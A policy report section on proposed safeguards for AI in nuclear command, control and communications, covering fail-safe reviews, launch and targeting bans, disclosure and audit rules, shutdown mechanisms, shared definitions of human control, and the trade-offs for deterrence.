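| Shared definitions | Governments promise the same thing | Apply the definition to each function | Whether published policies match it |

Fail-safe reviews are probably the easiest proposal to start, because a state benefits from its own review whatever its rivals do. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes them as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews that protect nuclear and related systems against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. The SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites a US review from 2022 and calls for future reviews to cover technical failures of AI models and threats to information security. The think tank CNAS (2025) also wants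 reviews of the US arsenal to consider AI.

According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, AI undermines the older reviews' assumptions that a system behaves largely as its designers intended, that people make the important judgments and that engineers can test the technology adequately. Qualified reviewers are also hard to find, since most people who build advanced models know little about nuclear operations and many nuclear operators know little about advanced models. A review every few years would miss a contractor's recent update to a model, so a major software change should probably trigger a new review.

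A review also has no effect unless somebody acts on it. NORAD requested a separate test computer before the 1979 alarm, but the request was not funded.

### Banning AI from particular jobs

Few people who work on nuclear command systems want to ban AI from them entirely, although such a ban would be simple to state. It would rule out the help with early warning that officials in the ChinaTalk discussion consider essential. It would also rule out AI that protects command networks from hackers, which War on the Rocks mentions as an area of continuing work.

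Proposals for narrower bans focus on launch and targeting. An older report, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, assesses AI by function and advises against automated retaliatory launch. In his July 2026 remarks, Kimball called for "firebreaks", automated blocks that would prevent any step toward nuclear use or escalation without human approval. His two examples were keeping warning software physically disconnected from launch authority and barring AI from choosing targets, either for war plans or during a nuclear conflict.

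A government could check the first of these, the firebreak, fairly well on its own system. An inspector can follow cables and confirm that no electronic path runs from the warning software to the missiles. The firebreak would stop a machine from launching by itself, but it would not stop a person who read a false warning on one screen and typed an order into another. In the event tree, it guarantees that the human steps exist but does not change the percentages.

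The targeting ban is harder to enforce because AI can influence targeting indirectly, which worries Shanahan. If an ordinary intelligence program located a mobile launcher and a planner added it to a strike plan by hand, inspectors would have to decide whether AI had selected that target.

Rivals would find such bans even harder to check. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare the problem to inspections under the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz know of no equivalent measurement that would reveal harmful behavior in an AI system in advance. Research into the inner workings of neural networks might one day provide one, but even experts in the field don't yet find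 its results convincing.

Su and colleagues propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. It would also cover craft that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so that states couldn't evade the ban by relabeling them. In 2023 members of Congress introduced a narrower bill, which would have denied federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapon system. Satellites might spot a large uncrewed submarine at its base, but they could not measure how much its software decides. A ban on nuclear weapons aboard all uncrewed patrol craft would therefore be easier to verify than an agreement about autonomy, though it would require Russia to give up Poseidon.

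### Labels on advice, and an empty chair

Under a disclosure rule, the commanders in the cargo ship case would have known that a chatbot had identified the cargo. Auditors could test the rule by tracing every important claim in a sample of reports to its source. Once nearly every report contains some AI work, a general label is no longer informative, so the label would have to identify the particular claims that relied on AI and show whether a person had confirmed them.

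Another proposal is disclosure to other countries. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a standing group of government experts on the AI tools in their command systems and on their precautions. He also asks for independent audits in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*. States would surely leave out whatever they most wanted to hide. They might agree more readily on how to test. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) points out that commercial AI has produced standards and testing practices that are already partly public, so two governments could promise to use the same published test without showing each other the results.

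The easiest rule to test is that the system should not send an order if the operator does nothing. Testers could stage an alarm on a copy of the system, leave the operator's chair empty and see whether an order goes out. They could repeat the test with a cut telephone line or a frozen screen. The result is yes or no, so nobody has to estimate a small probability. The test would also reveal a system that had moved from human approval to human supervision without its managers noticing, as the Patriot crews' launchers did in 2003.

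Su and colleagues suggest a related measure, a shutdown mechanism for AI in the nuclear domain, modeled on a commitment that technology companies made in Seoul in 2024. In a crisis, officers might take the sudden shutdown of a warning system as a sign of attack, so switching off the AI should return them to an older display rather than a blank one.

That older display would need its own path from the sensors. If a channel without AI caught nine in ten of the shared-cause errors in the earlier example, the risk from those errors would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 per year. But a second channel does not help if it runs through the same faulty computer, and the computers that failed in 1979 and 1980 contained no modern AI. Officers would also have to practice with the older display. An exercise with the AI switched off would show whether they could still assess an alarm in time.

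### Agreeing on what the words mean

Several of these proposals would be much easier to put into a treaty if governments defined their terms the same way. They differ on “nuclear command, control and communications” (NC3) as well as on “human control”. According to Su and colleagues, NC3 in China refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for watching the world, planning, deciding and directing forces. A ban on AI in NC3 might therefore cover much more in the United States than in China.

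Su and colleagues recommend that states discuss human control separately for each function, outside the long-running talks on conventional autonomous weapons, and suggest that a UN study could collect states' views. A definition based on what happens if no one acts would help these discussions. For example, two governments could agree that human control of launch means that no order leaves the command center unless an authorized person acts after seeing the warning. This would exclude systems that send the order unless a person vetoes it, as well as Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode.

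Some resistance comes from non-nuclear states. According to Su and colleagues, officials from these states questioned the nuclear clause in the American-led declaration on military AI, and it was removed as a result. They feared that a promise of human control would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Better definitions would not remove that objection, because it is to the weapons themselves.

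The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, a joint project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, aims to turn such ideas into a list of specific policies. The partners plan to test these policies in tabletop exercises for the American system, then ask experts on other countries' forces whether they would work there. That order makes sense, but a safeguard that works for the United States may work very badly for a country with fewer submarines.

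### Would these limits weaken deterrence?

Military officers can object that these limits strengthen the “never” half of the always/never rule by weakening the “always” half. If two warning channels must agree and each misses 1 percent of real attacks, together they will miss about 2 percent. Kimball quotes General Cotton as saying in 2024 that advanced AI provides “decision advantage” and improves deterrence, so commanders may see each restriction as helping the enemy.

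The drawback looks small for the United States, because its submarines could still retaliate after an attack that the warning system had missed. Officers could still fairly ask for a second limit, on the probability that a genuine order fails to reach the forces, because Saltini and Pan's limit covers only accidental launch. A command system that could never launch anything would meet it. With both limits, officers would have to show how much a given safeguard reduced reliability, and its supporters would have to show how much risk it removed.

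The dispute over targeting is harder to settle with numbers. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said in August 2026 that the United States would focus on “rationally employable, limited options” to manage escalation. Software that finds targets and compares plans would help commanders tailor a small strike to a fast-moving war, so Kimball's ban would hamper them. Kimball would not regret this, because he thinks more usable nuclear options make nuclear war more likely. Colby and Kimball disagree about whether a country should prepare to fight a limited nuclear war, and a rule about AI can't resolve that.

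The objection is strongest for states that doubt their forces would survive a first strike. Saltini and Pan expect these states to accept more risk from AI in return for speed, and Su and colleagues warn that fear of falling behind may push them toward launching on warning. Such states are unlikely to accept strict limits on their command systems while a rival uses AI to hunt for their submarines and mobile missiles.

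They might accept limits on both at once. Su and colleagues point to the Soviet-American agreements on incidents at sea (1972) and dangerous military activities (1989), which regulated behavior rather than the number of weapons. A modern version could set rules for uncrewed craft that operate near another country's nuclear forces. Each side could often see a breach without inspecting the other's code.
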